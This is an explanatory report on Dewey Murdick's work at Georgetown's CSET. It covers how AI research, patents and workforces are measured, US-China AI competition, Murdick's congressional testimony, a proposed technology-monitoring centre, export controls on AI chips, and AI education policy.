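# Dewey Murdick on measuring AI and US AI strategy at CSET

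## Murdick's career and how he judges which country leads in AI

Dewey Murdick is a researcher and former US government official who specialises in technology forecasting and using data for policymaking. From 2021 until September 2025 he led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET opened in 2019 and studies what advances in AI, computing and biotechnology mean for national security.

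Murdick holds a doctorate in engineering physics. According to his CSET biography, he co-founded an office for anticipatory intelligence at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies, and served as chief analytics officer and deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security. He then directed science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, before joining CSET as its founding director of data science. Helen Toner, who had helped build the centre from the start, took over as interim head on 2 September 2025 (CSET, 2025). Murdick stayed at Georgetown. His current staff profile, Georgetown University's *Dewey Murdick*, describes work on teaching and learning, including research into how students can use AI and still think critically.

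Murdick testified before Congress three times as head of CSET. He appeared on 11 May 2022 at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's hearing *Countering the People's Republic of China's Economic and Technological Plan for Dominance* (2022), on 22 June 2023 at the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and on 19 September 2023 before the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on emerging threats. Members of Congress wanted to know whether China was winning. Murdick's answers drew on several years of trying to count AI research, in which he and his colleagues had found that the result depends heavily on the counting method.

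### Counting AI papers

Anyone who compares countries by their AI research must first decide which papers are about AI. The usual method is a keyword search, which collects every paper that contains a listed term such as "neural network". This is easy to do, but the field's vocabulary changes quickly, and experts disagree about which terms belong on the list.

In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) based their definition of AI research on the subject labels that scientists choose when they post papers on arXiv, a free online repository whose editors review the choices. They counted a paper as AI research if it had at least one of six labels: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, language processing, robotics or multiagent systems. Of the 1,060,321 papers posted between 2010 and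 2019, 107,380 met this definition.

The team used these labelled papers to build a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. SciBERT, a language model built for scientific text, converts each title and abstract into numbers, and the classifier learns which numerical patterns go with an AI label. The team trained it on 80% of the papers, used 10% to evaluate it during training, and kept the last 10% for the final test.

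On that test the classifier had a precision of 0.83, meaning that 83% of the papers it marked as AI carried one of the six labels. Its recall was 0.85, meaning that it found 85% of the papers with one of those labels. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 2 × 0.83 × 0.85 ÷ (0.83 + 0.85), or 0.84. CSET's own list of 100 keywords and patterns had an F1 of only 0.55. Its precision was 0.76, but its recall was 0.43, so it missed more than half of the AI papers. The team also rebuilt a hybrid method from the publisher Elsevier that weighs 797 terms statistically. Its F1 was 0.59.

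The keyword list did best on papers from 2019, the year CSET wrote it, and steadily worse on older ones. A definition drawn from arXiv goes out of date more slowly, because authors keep labelling new work and the classifier can learn from it. Users can also add or drop a subject and see whether their conclusions change.

Separate versions of the classifier for single subjects scored 0.86 for language processing and 0.84 for computer vision, but only 0.59 for machine learning, where the program found fewer than half of the relevant papers. A bigger concern is whether the classifier works outside arXiv. The team wanted to label Web of Science, a commercial index with 26.7 million publications from the same decade, most of them journal articles and many from fields unrelated to AI. Nobody had labelled those publications by arXiv's scheme, so the team could only check the results indirectly,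 for example by testing whether the program recognised articles in established AI journals.

CSET has kept improving the method. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) report a newer classifier with 89% precision and 87% recall. They also tested it on papers from the top AI conferences, nearly all of which a good method should recognise. It found 81% of them, compared with 50% for keywords. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to cybersecurity and to chip design and manufacture.

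CSET groups papers into research clusters to see where in science people are using AI, which a total count of AI papers doesn't show. CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* describes the procedure, which starts from a merged collection containing roughly 90% of the world's scientific literature. Software follows the citations between papers and groups those that cite one another more than they cite papers in other clusters. The Map of Science, a public tool that CSET released in October 2021, draws each cluster as a dot and places clusters with strong citation links close together.

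The classifier then labels the English-language papers in each cluster, a keyword search labels the Chinese ones, and the map shows what share of the cluster's papers are about AI. For example, a cluster on tumour imaging in which one paper in ten is about AI would stand out as a place where AI is entering medicine. CSET advises analysts to trust the share only if at least half of the cluster's papers are labelled and the cluster is no more than 20 years old. By 2023 the map held over 120,000 clusters.

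Because papers cite work in other languages, clusters include papers that are in neither English nor Chinese. Clusters are somewhat less accurate for single papers, though. If an analyst counts whole clusters as AI or not AI, the count misses an AI paper in a cluster of chemistry papers.

### How the definition changes the answer

In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) tested three methods of identifying AI research, using articles published since 2010. The classifier marked 1.73 million articles as AI, the Elsevier hybrid 1.42 million and the keyword search 1.08 million. All three identified the same 504,000 articles, which is 18.8% of those identified by at least one method. The overlap was higher among the most-cited 1% of articles, but still only 32%.

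They then estimated when China overtook the United States, using each country's share of the most-cited 1% of AI articles as a rough sign of leadership, and arrived at 2018. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, had asked much the same question a year earlier and projected 2025. Murdick and his colleagues traced the seven-year gap to differences in method that few readers would have noticed. The two groups' definitions of AI overlapped by only 29%, and they assigned one article in ten to different countries. They also used different citation data and handled ties differently at the cutoff for the top 1%, where many articles have the same number of citations.

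The picture changes again inside the field:

| Area of research | China's share passes the EU's | China's share passes the US share |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 2015 | 2018 |
| Computer vision | 2014 | 2017 |
| Robotics | 2017 | 2019 |
| Language processing | 2019 | Not by 2019 |

A policymaker who saw only the first row would have missed both China's early lead in computer vision and the American lead in language processing. The dates also shift by one to three years depending on the database, and a looser cut-off than the top 1% raises China's share. Murdick and colleagues called the whole exercise a simple and imperfect approximation of national competition. That seems right, since citations measure how much attention a paper got from other researchers, not whether anyone built something with it.

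Schoeberl and colleagues compared four ways of finding AI papers, and China published more than the United States under all of them. China's share ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the method, while the American share stayed at 13% or 14%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, especially since around a fifth of the papers had no known country.

### Patents and forecasts

Patents are the next most obvious thing to count, and because they describe inventions, they are closer to products than papers are. Thomas and Murdick (2020), in *Patents and Artificial Intelligence*, used a worldwide database of 155,770 patent families, each consisting of all the filings for one invention. Patent offices around the world published ten times as many AI patent applications in 2019 as in 2013, and examiners had not yet examined most of them.

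Across all technologies, yearly applications to the Chinese patent office rose from 241,000 in 2009 to 1.4 million in 2019, while those to the US office rose from 456,000 to 621,000. Judged by these counts alone, China had overtaken the United States in invention.

There were good reasons to doubt China's patent numbers. The Chinese government gave subsidies and tax breaks to companies that filed, which rewarded filing regardless of the invention's quality. In 2017 the Chinese office granted only 26% of applications from Chinese residents, against 68% from foreigners. Chinese applicants also sought protection abroad for just 4% of their applications in 2016, while American applicants did so for over 40%. But Thomas and Murdick did not dismiss the Chinese numbers. By 2019 the office was granting 45% of the applications it examined, close to the rate in established systems, and China had become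 the largest user of the main international filing route. The 45% covers foreign and domestic applicants together, so it can't be compared directly with the 26%, but it still suggests that quality was rising.

Patent data would have other problems even if every application were sound. Applications filed in a country don't always come from inventors there, and about half of those at the US office come from overseas. Patent offices keep applications secret for 18 months. American law treats algorithms as abstract ideas, so applicants have to show a practical use beyond the algorithm. Much important AI work may therefore never appear in patent data. Patents are more useful for showing which areas of AI a country focuses on. Chinese AI patents concentrated on computer vision, Japanese ones on control systems and Korean ones on speech, while American patents were spread more evenly.

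Papers and patents describe the past. CSET also tried to forecast future events through Foretell, a pilot project in crowd forecasting, which pools many people's estimates of how likely an event is. The project combined forecasts of near-term events with historical data and connected them to larger questions that policymakers cared about. The idea was that a vague question, such as where US–China relations are heading, becomes easier to handle once it is linked to several specific events that people can forecast and later check.

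### Papers, people and population

Frank Lucas, the committee's chairman, opened the June 2023 House hearing by citing a Stanford ranking of universities by number of AI papers. Chinese institutions took nine of the top ten places, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came tenth. Murdick's team had learned to distrust this kind of figure. Representative Brian Babin of Texas later asked Murdick how concerned he was about China's pace.

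Murdick began by explaining to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology how to compare countries in AI. People start with research, he said, because it is "an easy place to count", but patents, investment, talent and job postings matter as well. Population also matters. China's was four and a quarter times that of the United States in 2021, so one should expect China to produce larger numbers of almost everything.

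Adjusting for population changes the comparison in Murdick's own figures. A footnote in *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (Murdick, 2023) reports that 1.6 million Chinese undergraduates finished degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in 2019, against 412,000 in the United States, a ratio of 3.9 to 1. Dividing that by the population ratio of 4.25 gives about 0.91, which means China produced roughly 9% fewer STEM graduates per head than the United States. Because the graduate figures are from 2019 and the population figures are from 2021, the calculation supports only the conclusion that China was slightly behind per head.

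The same adjustment for population changes the comparison more for AI papers. With the newer CSET classifier, China's share is 38%, 2.7 times the American share of 14%, so the US is well ahead in papers per person.

It is less clear that per-head figures suit Murdick's purpose. They show a country's effort relative to its size and help calm alarm about large totals, but rivalry between states depends largely on totals. China's population explains why it has 1.6 million new graduates, but its government can still draw on all of them to staff laboratories and chip factories.

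For totals, Murdick changed the comparison by counting US allies with the United States. He told Representative Haley Stevens of Michigan that together they are stronger than China on many measures, from research output to investment. For AI papers alone, the comparison is close. The American and EU shares add up to 30% at most, so the claim depends on how much Britain, Japan, South Korea and others contribute.

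### What Murdick concluded about China

In his Senate testimony of May 2022, Murdick also used what Chinese analysts write about their own country, summarising an assessment from the Institute for International and Strategic Studies at Peking University. The assessment put China ahead in AI research aimed at products, such as face and speech recognition and computer vision, and in training large numbers of people. It rated China and the United States as comparable in basic research, measured by papers and citations. It put China behind in original and groundbreaking work and in attracting and keeping the best researchers, and described a large American lead in AI chips, algorithms and military uses of AI.

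He also told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence about a 2018 series of articles in which a Chinese state-run newspaper named nearly three dozen technologies where foreign sanctions could hurt China. They ranged from high-strength steel for rocket engines to lidar, the laser sensors that many unmanned vehicles use to detect their surroundings.

Such documents need careful reading, because an author who wants more state funding has reason to dwell on weaknesses, while one who wants promotion may play them down. The Peking University assessment is more believable because it fits other kinds of evidence. Its authors claimed a lead in computer vision, the field where Chinese papers first overtook American ones and where Chinese patents concentrate. The weaknesses they admitted are harder to check this way, because counts of papers and patents don't measure originality or a country's ability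 to attract top talent.

By 2023 Murdick was calling China a "peer innovator", never far ahead or far behind, but "not 10 feet tall". He compared the rivalry to a wrestling match in which each side answers the other's moves and neither should panic when the opponent gets a hand on its shoulder. If China adapts to whatever the United States does, he reasoned, the US government has to keep checking whether its measures, including export controls, still work. He also did not want fear of China to become an excuse for leaving AI companies without oversight.

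Murdick thought the two countries wanted different things from AI. He said China's top priorities included mass surveillance and command and control (systems that help a central authority direct its forces), though he admitted that this might be an oversimplification. Deploying large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, did not appear to him to be a high priority for China. He reasoned that a chatbot might bring up the Tiananmen Square massacre or compare the president to Winnie the Pooh, and that the Communist Party would not tolerate a system it could not control.

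That claim has not held up well. By 2025 Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were releasing language models that competed internationally. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American systems by some months. Murdick did hedge, and he was talking about what China's leaders wanted to deploy, not what its engineers could build. The political worry was also real, and he noted that Beijing was already writing restrictive rules. His mistake was to treat censorship as a reason why language models would stay a low priority, when companies went on to build them under those rules. His broader judgement has held up much better, since a lag of some months is about what one would expect from a rival that is never far ahead or far behind.

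Murdick's own measures might have warned him. He supported his claim about language models with a political argument, although his team had a relevant count. In the 2020 figures, language processing was the area where the United States still led, which fits what he told Congress. But China had passed the European Union in that area in 2019, so its language research was already gaining ground. An updated count by subject that didn't wait for citations to build up would have been a sensible place to look. The list he gave Babin also included job postings for engineers who train language models and investment in the companies that hire them, both of which can change before a product appears. Patents would have been the slowest guide because of the 18 months of secrecy.

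The measures Murdick listed for Babin are all signs of effort, and a country can make a great effort and get poor results. Companies may also stop publishing their best work, so a paper count could fall while their capability rises. Murdick's list did not include the direct check of giving Chinese and American models the same tasks and comparing their results.

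## A government centre to monitor technology and check whether policy works

Comparing American and Chinese technology takes continuous work, and Murdick thought nobody in the US government was responsible for it. In May 2022 he told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that China had more than 60,000 people working on open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as papers, patents and tenders. To his knowledge, no part of the US government had developed a scalable response. He asked Congress to support technology monitoring, the continuous tracking of science and technology at home and abroad. A year later he argued that the government should monitor the effects of its own policies just as closely.

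### Where the figure of 60,000 comes from

Murdick gave the senators no source for the number. *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center* (Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues, 2020), a CSET memo he co-wrote, gives none either. The likely origin is *China's Use of Open Sources*, a chapter of *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013) by William Hannas, James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi. Hannas and Puglisi also co-wrote the memo, and Mulvenon testified beside Murdick at the Senate hearing. The chapter takes the figure, which describes 1985, from a 1993 essay by Miao Qihao, who had run the Shanghai branch of China's national institute for scientific and technical information.

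The number was 37 years old when Murdick used it. Most of Miao's 60,000 seem to have worked in about 3,000 small units inside companies and laboratories. Their work ranged from sifting and repackaging documents to reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how to make it).

Liu and Wang (1987), two employees of the national institute, reported a similar count of 68,000 full-time and 30,000 part-time workers in 1985 in *Estudo preliminar sobre a política nacional de informação científica e tecnológica*. Later figures from China's science ministry are much lower, but they cover only the specialised institutes and leave out those inside several defence companies.

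| Year | People counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Full-time staff, whole system | 8,000 | Liu and Wang |
| 1985 | Full-time staff, whole system | 60,000 | Miao, cited in *China's Use of Open Sources* |
| 1985 | Full-time staff, whole system | 68,000 | Liu and Wang |
| 1995 | Staff of institutes only | About 20,000 | Science ministry, cited in *China's Use of Open Sources* |
| 2005 | Staff of institutes only | 15,782 | Science ministry, cited in *China's Use of Open Sources* |

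CSET has also used a larger number. *China's STI Operations* (2021) put the workforce at some 100,000, including field operatives, and Hannas told a House hearing in October 2023 that it was more than 100,000. Liu and Wang's full-time and part-time workers total 98,000, so this figure may also date from 1985, though the near match doesn't prove it. The figure also depends on a broad definition of the workforce. *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) listed talent spotters at factories and members of business intelligence groups among the country's "S&T intelligence workers".

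A headcount from 1985 is a poor measure of what China's state system for this work can do now, or of what the United States would need. The system was large, and by 1966 it offered its users 11,000 foreign periodicals and more than five million foreign patents. But in 1989 China's science commission complained that staff still did most document handling by hand and that some regions held duplicate collections nobody used. Labour was also very cheap. The whole system ran on 273 million yuan in 1985, roughly $78 million at the time, or about $800 for each worker.

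The Chinese system also had a different purpose. Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi argued that China gathered foreign research mainly to avoid the cost and risk of doing its own. Avoiding surprises takes far fewer people than copying products, and Murdick did not ask for anything close to 60,000.

### What Murdick wanted to build

Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico asked Murdick what he would create if he were in charge. Murdick said he would answer as an idealist, and described an independent organisation with perhaps several hundred analysts and data collectors, about half of them in the Washington area and the rest around the country, close to where people develop new technology. It would get money from across the government and take part when officials made decisions, but its main job would be analysis. He guessed it might cost a couple of hundred million dollars, without saying over what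 period.

In his written statement, *Dewey Murdick's Testimony Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, Murdick listed questions the centre would help answer, including which research to fund or stop funding, which foreign experts to work with, and where technology was leaking abroad. The CSET memo proposed the National Science Foundation, an independent federal agency that funds research, as a model.

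Murdick insisted that the centre stay outside the intelligence community, partly for legal reasons. Chhabra and colleagues wrote that the laws governing intelligence agencies make it hard for them to share information with outsiders or to compare foreign capabilities with American ones. Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, also complained that intelligence staff could study Chinese companies but not American ones.

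The other reason was incentives, as American agencies value secrets most and treat public material as an aid to understanding them. Murdick wanted analysts to build a broad picture from public sources first, then add classified information to answer questions that public sources could not. Universities, companies and state governments could use the unclassified part, which they need because they are often the targets of technology theft and rarely have security clearances.

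Mulvenon agreed that China was well suited to this approach. Its plans, journals, patents, company records and military tenders were all public, though in Chinese. But he said that when a Chinese plan attracts too much attention in English, it tends to disappear from the Chinese internet. A monitoring centre would have to save copies early, and its own work might cause sources to disappear.

The third witness, Nazak Nikakhtar, gave better evidence of the limits. She was a trade lawyer who had served as acting head of export controls at the Commerce Department, where she had also worked on reviews of foreign investment. She said she often stayed until three in the morning searching public sources for the real owners of companies. She sometimes found good data, but never exactly what she needed to settle a case. More analysts may not help if an owner has hidden behind several shell companies,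 but a law that forces disclosure would.

Murdick also distrusted fixed lists of important technologies. Warner said he had asked which technologies mattered most and received different lists from the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, the Commerce Department and the White House. Mulvenon recalled a 1996 Pentagon list that everyone could use until it went out of date, because nobody updated it as promised. Murdick answered that lists are always a problem when technology keeps changing, and that the government needed people who could keep studying the field. Nikakhtar thought that combining two existing lists would work quite well.

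She had a practical point, because export controls need lists. An exporter has to know before shipping whether a product needs a licence, and a customs officer can't enforce rules based on a general sense of where technology is heading. The centre could at best keep the lists up to date.

Under Murdick's design, the centre would take money from other departments, so it might hesitate to tell them that their policies had failed. The Commerce Department, for example, could end up paying for a study of its own export controls. A fixed budget from Congress would protect the centre better, and it would be consistent with Murdick's written call for "sustained funding". CSET also had an interest in the proposal because it had already built a prototype, as Murdick told the committee.

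### What became of the proposals

Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado was already working on a bill, and at the hearing he described an Office of Technology Net Assessment that would combine intelligence, public sources and commercial data to compare the United States with its rivals. Murdick welcomed the idea, provided that the office had the authority to study both sides and reasons to start from public sources. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed an open-source body and a separate centre for economic and technological intelligence. It presented both as steps for the intelligence community to take, whereas Murdick wanted his centre to be outside that community.

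In June 2023 Bennet, Warner and Todd Young of Indiana introduced a bill to create an Office of Global Competition Analysis. Murdick mentioned the office to the House science committee that month as one of several models before Congress. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Three goals that can conflict

In 2022 Murdick described three kinds of response to China: run faster, slow competitors down, and monitor the technology landscape. In his House testimony in June 2023, he named three goals that he heard in what US leaders were saying: drive innovation ("run faster"), impede adversaries in crucial areas ("tech protect"), and make sure that people use AI safely and in line with American values ("consumer safety"). He now treated monitoring as the way to check progress on all three goals.

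*The Policy Playbook*, which Murdick wrote with Jack Corrigan and Melissa Flagg and which CSET published the same month, uses the same goals. It argues for treating technology policy as a connected system, because a government that changes one part will affect the others.

Murdick gave the House two examples. A ban on selling advanced chips to China is meant to protect technology, but it takes customers away from American chip companies, which may then have less reason to develop the next generation of chips. A race to out-innovate everyone may bring new products sooner, but companies that fear falling behind have less time for security. He compared this to the software industry's habit of releasing products quickly and fixing them later.

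The second conflict lay behind his argument about fear of China. Companies and politicians can oppose almost any rule for AI by saying that China will win if American developers slow down. In his House testimony, Murdick rejected that excuse and urged the United States to manage AI's risks and protect people's rights. He expected this to help the country set the rules that others follow.

That expectation is the weakest part of the argument. Other countries may copy American rules, or they may prefer whichever products are cheaper, and Murdick offered no evidence either way. He had also just explained that measures for one goal can harm another, so he could hardly claim that oversight would have no downsides. His case is stronger as an argument that anyone who says a particular safety rule would give China the lead should have to show how large the effect would be.

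Murdick thought poor information made fear worse. When Senator Dianne Feinstein of California regretted the loss of friendly contacts with China, he answered that the government limits its options if it assumes that China only wants to destroy the United States. He thought China's leaders wanted respect and fewer weaknesses that others could exploit, though he did not call their aims benevolent. In his view, Americans who understood China better could deal with it without being naive or alarmed. He also told the House that China tends to overestimate American abilities, so each side may be reacting to an exaggerated view of the other's strength.

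### How to tell whether export controls work

Export controls are legal limits on selling or transferring listed technology to other countries. Murdick supported them in some cases, but he told the Senate they would not work on their own for long. Buyers can get around them, several governments have to cooperate, and the controls give companies a reason to move abroad and China a reason to develop substitutes. He wanted the government to use controls selectively, together with support for innovation and constant monitoring.

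To judge a control on AI chips, he said, the government should find out whether it cuts off the adversary's access, whether it harms American competitiveness and whether it leads to workarounds. Each needs different evidence:

- **Access.** Analysts would need to know how many restricted chips Chinese developers have and what they can do with them. They would also need an estimate of what those developers would have built without the controls. A gap between American and Chinese models isn't enough, because there was a gap before the controls began.
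- **Harm to US companies.** Lost sales are easy to count. The harder part is whether the companies then spend less on research, and whether foreign competitors use the sales they gain to catch up.
- **Workarounds.** These include smuggling, renting computers in a third country, buying weaker chips that the rules still allow, and designing software that needs fewer chips. Customs data might reveal some smuggling, but better software would show up in research papers.

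The measures can also give conflicting results. A control might delay China by a year but also encourage it to build a chip industry that no later control could affect. An evaluator would call the control a success after one year, but might change their mind after ten.

Murdick mentioned the satellite industry of the 1980s as a precedent in a single sentence, but the decade seems to be wrong. The well-known case began in 1999, when a law passed by Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Members were angry that American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches. Even ordinary satellite parts could now need a weapons licence. European manufacturers began advertising satellites without American components, and some of these satellites flew on Chinese rockets. American manufacturers lost market share. In 2014 the government moved most commercial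 satellites back to lighter rules but kept the ban on exports to China.

With the date corrected, the example supports Murdick's point about workarounds quite well. It is less clear how much of the lost business the rules caused, since demand for commercial satellites also fell after 2000 and European companies were already strong. The government took 15 years to reverse most of the change, the kind of delay regular evaluation is supposed to prevent.

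### The case for tighter controls

Nikakhtar thought the main problem with US export controls was that there were too few of them. She told the senators that American technology had helped China develop hypersonic weapons. She wanted the government to review American investments in China, restrict exports of sensitive data and narrow the exemption for fundamental research, which covers work that scientists intend to publish. She argued that companies could replace lost Chinese sales by investing at home and in allied countries.

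Two statistics at the hearing seemed to support her. Senator Susan Collins of Maine said that all but $500 million of the $107 billion in American exports to China in 2019 were exempt from controls or needed no licence. Nikakhtar added that in about 2018 or 2019 the government had granted or returned without action 99.1% of licence applications.

Neither number shows that controls were too weak, since both measure what officials did with exports rather than what China gained from them. Total exports include soybeans and many other goods that nobody wants to restrict. The 99.1% combines approvals with applications that the agency returned without taking a position, and an exporter who needs a licence can't ship if the application is returned. Companies may also avoid applying when they expect a refusal.

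Nikakhtar's stronger evidence was that China restricts American officials who want to check how buyers use licensed technology, so the United States can't be sure that a supercomputer part sold for civilian research stays in civilian use. She concluded that the government should sell less. Murdick would presumably have agreed that the lack of information was serious, but he wanted to know what refusing sales would achieve before relying on it.

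They differed more over allies. Murdick told Warner that if one country tries to block a technology alone, others can go around it, and he favoured a formal alliance of the countries relevant to each issue. Nikakhtar preferred to decide case by case, since some allies fear Chinese retaliation and would rather cooperate quietly. On outbound investment, Mulvenon thought the United States should act first and let its allies catch up. That may be reasonable for American money, which Washington can regulate directly, but it works less well for chips, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the machines needed to produce them.

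### Chip controls in practice

In October 2022, five months after the hearing, the United States restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China. The controls have since produced evidence on all three of Murdick's questions, but much of it is hard to interpret.

The export controls seem to have made computing power scarcer in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Yet in December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which competed with leading American systems, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China to stay within the 2022 limits, and Washington did not close that gap until October 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore as much evidence of a loophole and good engineering as of how well the controls work.

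The cost to American companies is easier to see. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, another chip made for China, and the company recorded a $4.5 billion charge. Its total revenue that quarter was still 69% higher than a year earlier, which supports Nikakhtar's claim that companies can find other customers, at least during a boom. When the government allowed H20 sales again that summer, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. This fits Murdick's warning that controls push China towards its own products. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. Such frequent changes make it very difficult to tell what any one rule achieved.

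Smugglers have also got around the rules. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Prosecutions reveal only the smugglers who get caught, so they provide only a minimum estimate of the trade.

Chip controls don't prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers. The developer needs only access to those answers, and distillation can take much less computing power than discovering the same abilities independently. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models in this way. AI companies routinely distil their own models, and the dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use.

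If distillation explains much of China's progress, Chinese models could keep pace even while the chip controls work as intended. If it explains little, their progress is stronger evidence that the controls have failed or that Chinese engineers have learned to do more with fewer chips. To tell which is true, analysts would need the companies' records of who used their models and how, which a centre that started from papers and patents would not have.

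The same is true of outright theft. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). They wanted the intelligence community to put more resources into protecting American AI companies. Murdick's public-first approach would still help monitor research trends, investment and hiring. But to monitor distillation and espionage, his centre would have depended heavily on AI companies and on the intelligence agencies he wanted to keep it separate from.

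## The AI workforce and public knowledge of AI

In June 2023 Murdick told Congress that the importance of people had been CSET's most consistent finding since it began research in 2019. He wanted the United States to train more people to build AI systems, including people in non-technical jobs. He also wanted everyone else to have basic AI literacy, meaning enough knowledge to use AI well and take part in public decisions about it.

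### Who counts as an AI worker

In *The U.S. AI Workforce*, Gehlhaus and Mutis (2021) made CSET's first count of the people who build AI. They picked 54 occupations from the government's list and found that 14 million Americans worked in them in 2018, about 9% of all workers. About 7.8 million had technical jobs such as software developer, 4.4 million had product roles such as project management or legal compliance, and 1.9 million had commercial roles such as marketing. Almost half of these workers were therefore in non-technical jobs, which supports Murdick's view that it is a mistake to think only about people with doctorates.

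Gehlhaus and Mutis left out people who only use AI, but they counted everyone in the 54 occupations, including those who had never worked on AI. They wanted to know how many people could join an AI team with little extra training, which is a sensible question, but the answer is easy to misread. In an undated summary, also titled *The U.S. AI Workforce*, Murdick writes simply that the AI workforce made up about 9% of US employment in 2019. The summary's figures for China suggest the problem. Technical AI-related occupations made up 14% of 6.8 million Chinese job advertisements, but only about a tenth of those advertisements used terms such as "machine learning".

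CSET has replaced the old definition. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) count only jobs that need specialised skills and contribute directly to developing AI systems. They trained a classifier to recognise these jobs from the duties described in advertisements. Then, for each occupation, they multiplied the share of advertisements that were for AI development jobs by the number of people employed in that occupation.

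| Definition | Year | AI workers in the US | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 whole occupations | 2018 | 14 million | 8.9% |
| 54 whole occupations | 2022 | Not given | 10.4% |
| 54 whole occupations | 2026 | Nearly 28 million | Not given |
| AI development jobs only | 2026 | 519,000 | 0.3% |

The 2022 share comes from *The U.S. AI Workforce*, an update by CSET staff. The old total probably didn't double between 2018 and 2026. The earlier figures came from a Census Bureau survey and the latest one seems to come from online worker profiles, so the change in data source may explain much of the rise.

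The new figure also has weaknesses. In a test on 108 advertisements, the classifier found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly marked seven others. But AI jobs made up 42% of that test and only 0.3% of the 485 million advertisements in the full collection. If the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary advertisement in a thousand, it would add about 485,000 false results to a total of 1.6 million. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita also assume that advertisements reflect the jobs people already hold, which nobody has tested directly for AI.

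Even allowing for a large error, the number of people who build AI is far below 14 million. When Representative Max Miller of Ohio asked at the House science committee's hearing what workers AI needed, Murdick's first example was a landscaper who had trouble writing and used a language model to send proposals to customers. The example is a good argument for AI literacy, but the landscaper is a user, and CSET's workforce figures never included users. If only about three workers in a thousand develop AI, training for developers will reach few people, and most of the gains from wider training will have to come from people who use AI.

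### Schools, colleges and certificates

Murdick asked Congress to work with the states on AI education from kindergarten through high school, and to pay non-profit organisations to write teaching materials. He wanted community colleges, which mostly offer two-year courses, to provide "stackable" credentials, short qualifications that students can combine into a larger one. He also proposed grants or tax credits to encourage companies to help design the courses, and a new White House office to support AI education at these colleges.

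Murdick told Miller that someone with an English degree might later want to learn data science, and that a community college could teach it quickly. This example fits CSET's figures better than the idea of a two-year course replacing a degree does. CSET found that nearly 75% of workers in the technical AI occupations had at least a bachelor's degree in 2022, and that the share without one had fallen since 2018 in every category.

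CSET's *U.S. Demand for AI Certifications* (2021) examined a decade of job advertisements and found that employers rarely asked for AI certificates. Murdick proposed that the federal government set an example for private employers by giving job applicants credit for them. This could create demand, but it would not show that the certificates teach anything useful. To learn that, the government would need to compare how people with and without them perform at work.

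Murdick also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to publish a regularly updated list of AI jobs and the skills each one requires. Cybersecurity already has such a list, the NICE framework. CSET's revisions are the best argument for this proposal, because a government that can't tell whether there are half a million AI workers or 28 million will struggle to decide how many to train.

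Training is also the wrong remedy for some shortages. In The Hill, CSET researchers distinguished a national lack of talent from shortages in one place or organisation, which can result from low pay, poor hiring practices or few chances of promotion.

The federal government has since adopted several ideas close to Murdick's. In April 2025 President Trump signed an order creating a White House task force on AI education and a national AI competition for students. The order also gave AI priority in existing grants for teacher training and called for more apprenticeships. That August the Labor Department encouraged states to spend federal training money on AI literacy, and in February 2026 it published a framework for what such training should cover. These measures mostly direct existing money towards AI, and it is too early to know what students and workers have learned from them.

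Five days after Trump signed the order, Murdick and Vogel (2025), in *AI needs the equivalent of the 'black box' in aviation*, called for a national AI literacy initiative. Miriam Vogel runs EqualAI, a non-profit that helps companies govern their use of AI. Murdick and Vogel also praised the Consumers LEARN AI Act, a bill that would set up literacy programmes and regularly evaluate them. They define an AI-literate person as someone who can recognise when a system uses AI, work with it competently and make informed decisions about whether to use it.

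Murdick and Vogel wrote that only 30% of American adults understand how AI appears in everyday life. The number seems to come from a Pew Research Center survey of December 2022, in which 30% of adults correctly identified the use of AI in all six examples and another 38% got three to five right. The survey tested whether people could recognise AI in products such as fitness trackers, which is only the first part of Murdick and Vogel's definition. It is weak evidence of whether people can work with a chatbot, and ChatGPT had been released only two weeks earlier.

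### International students

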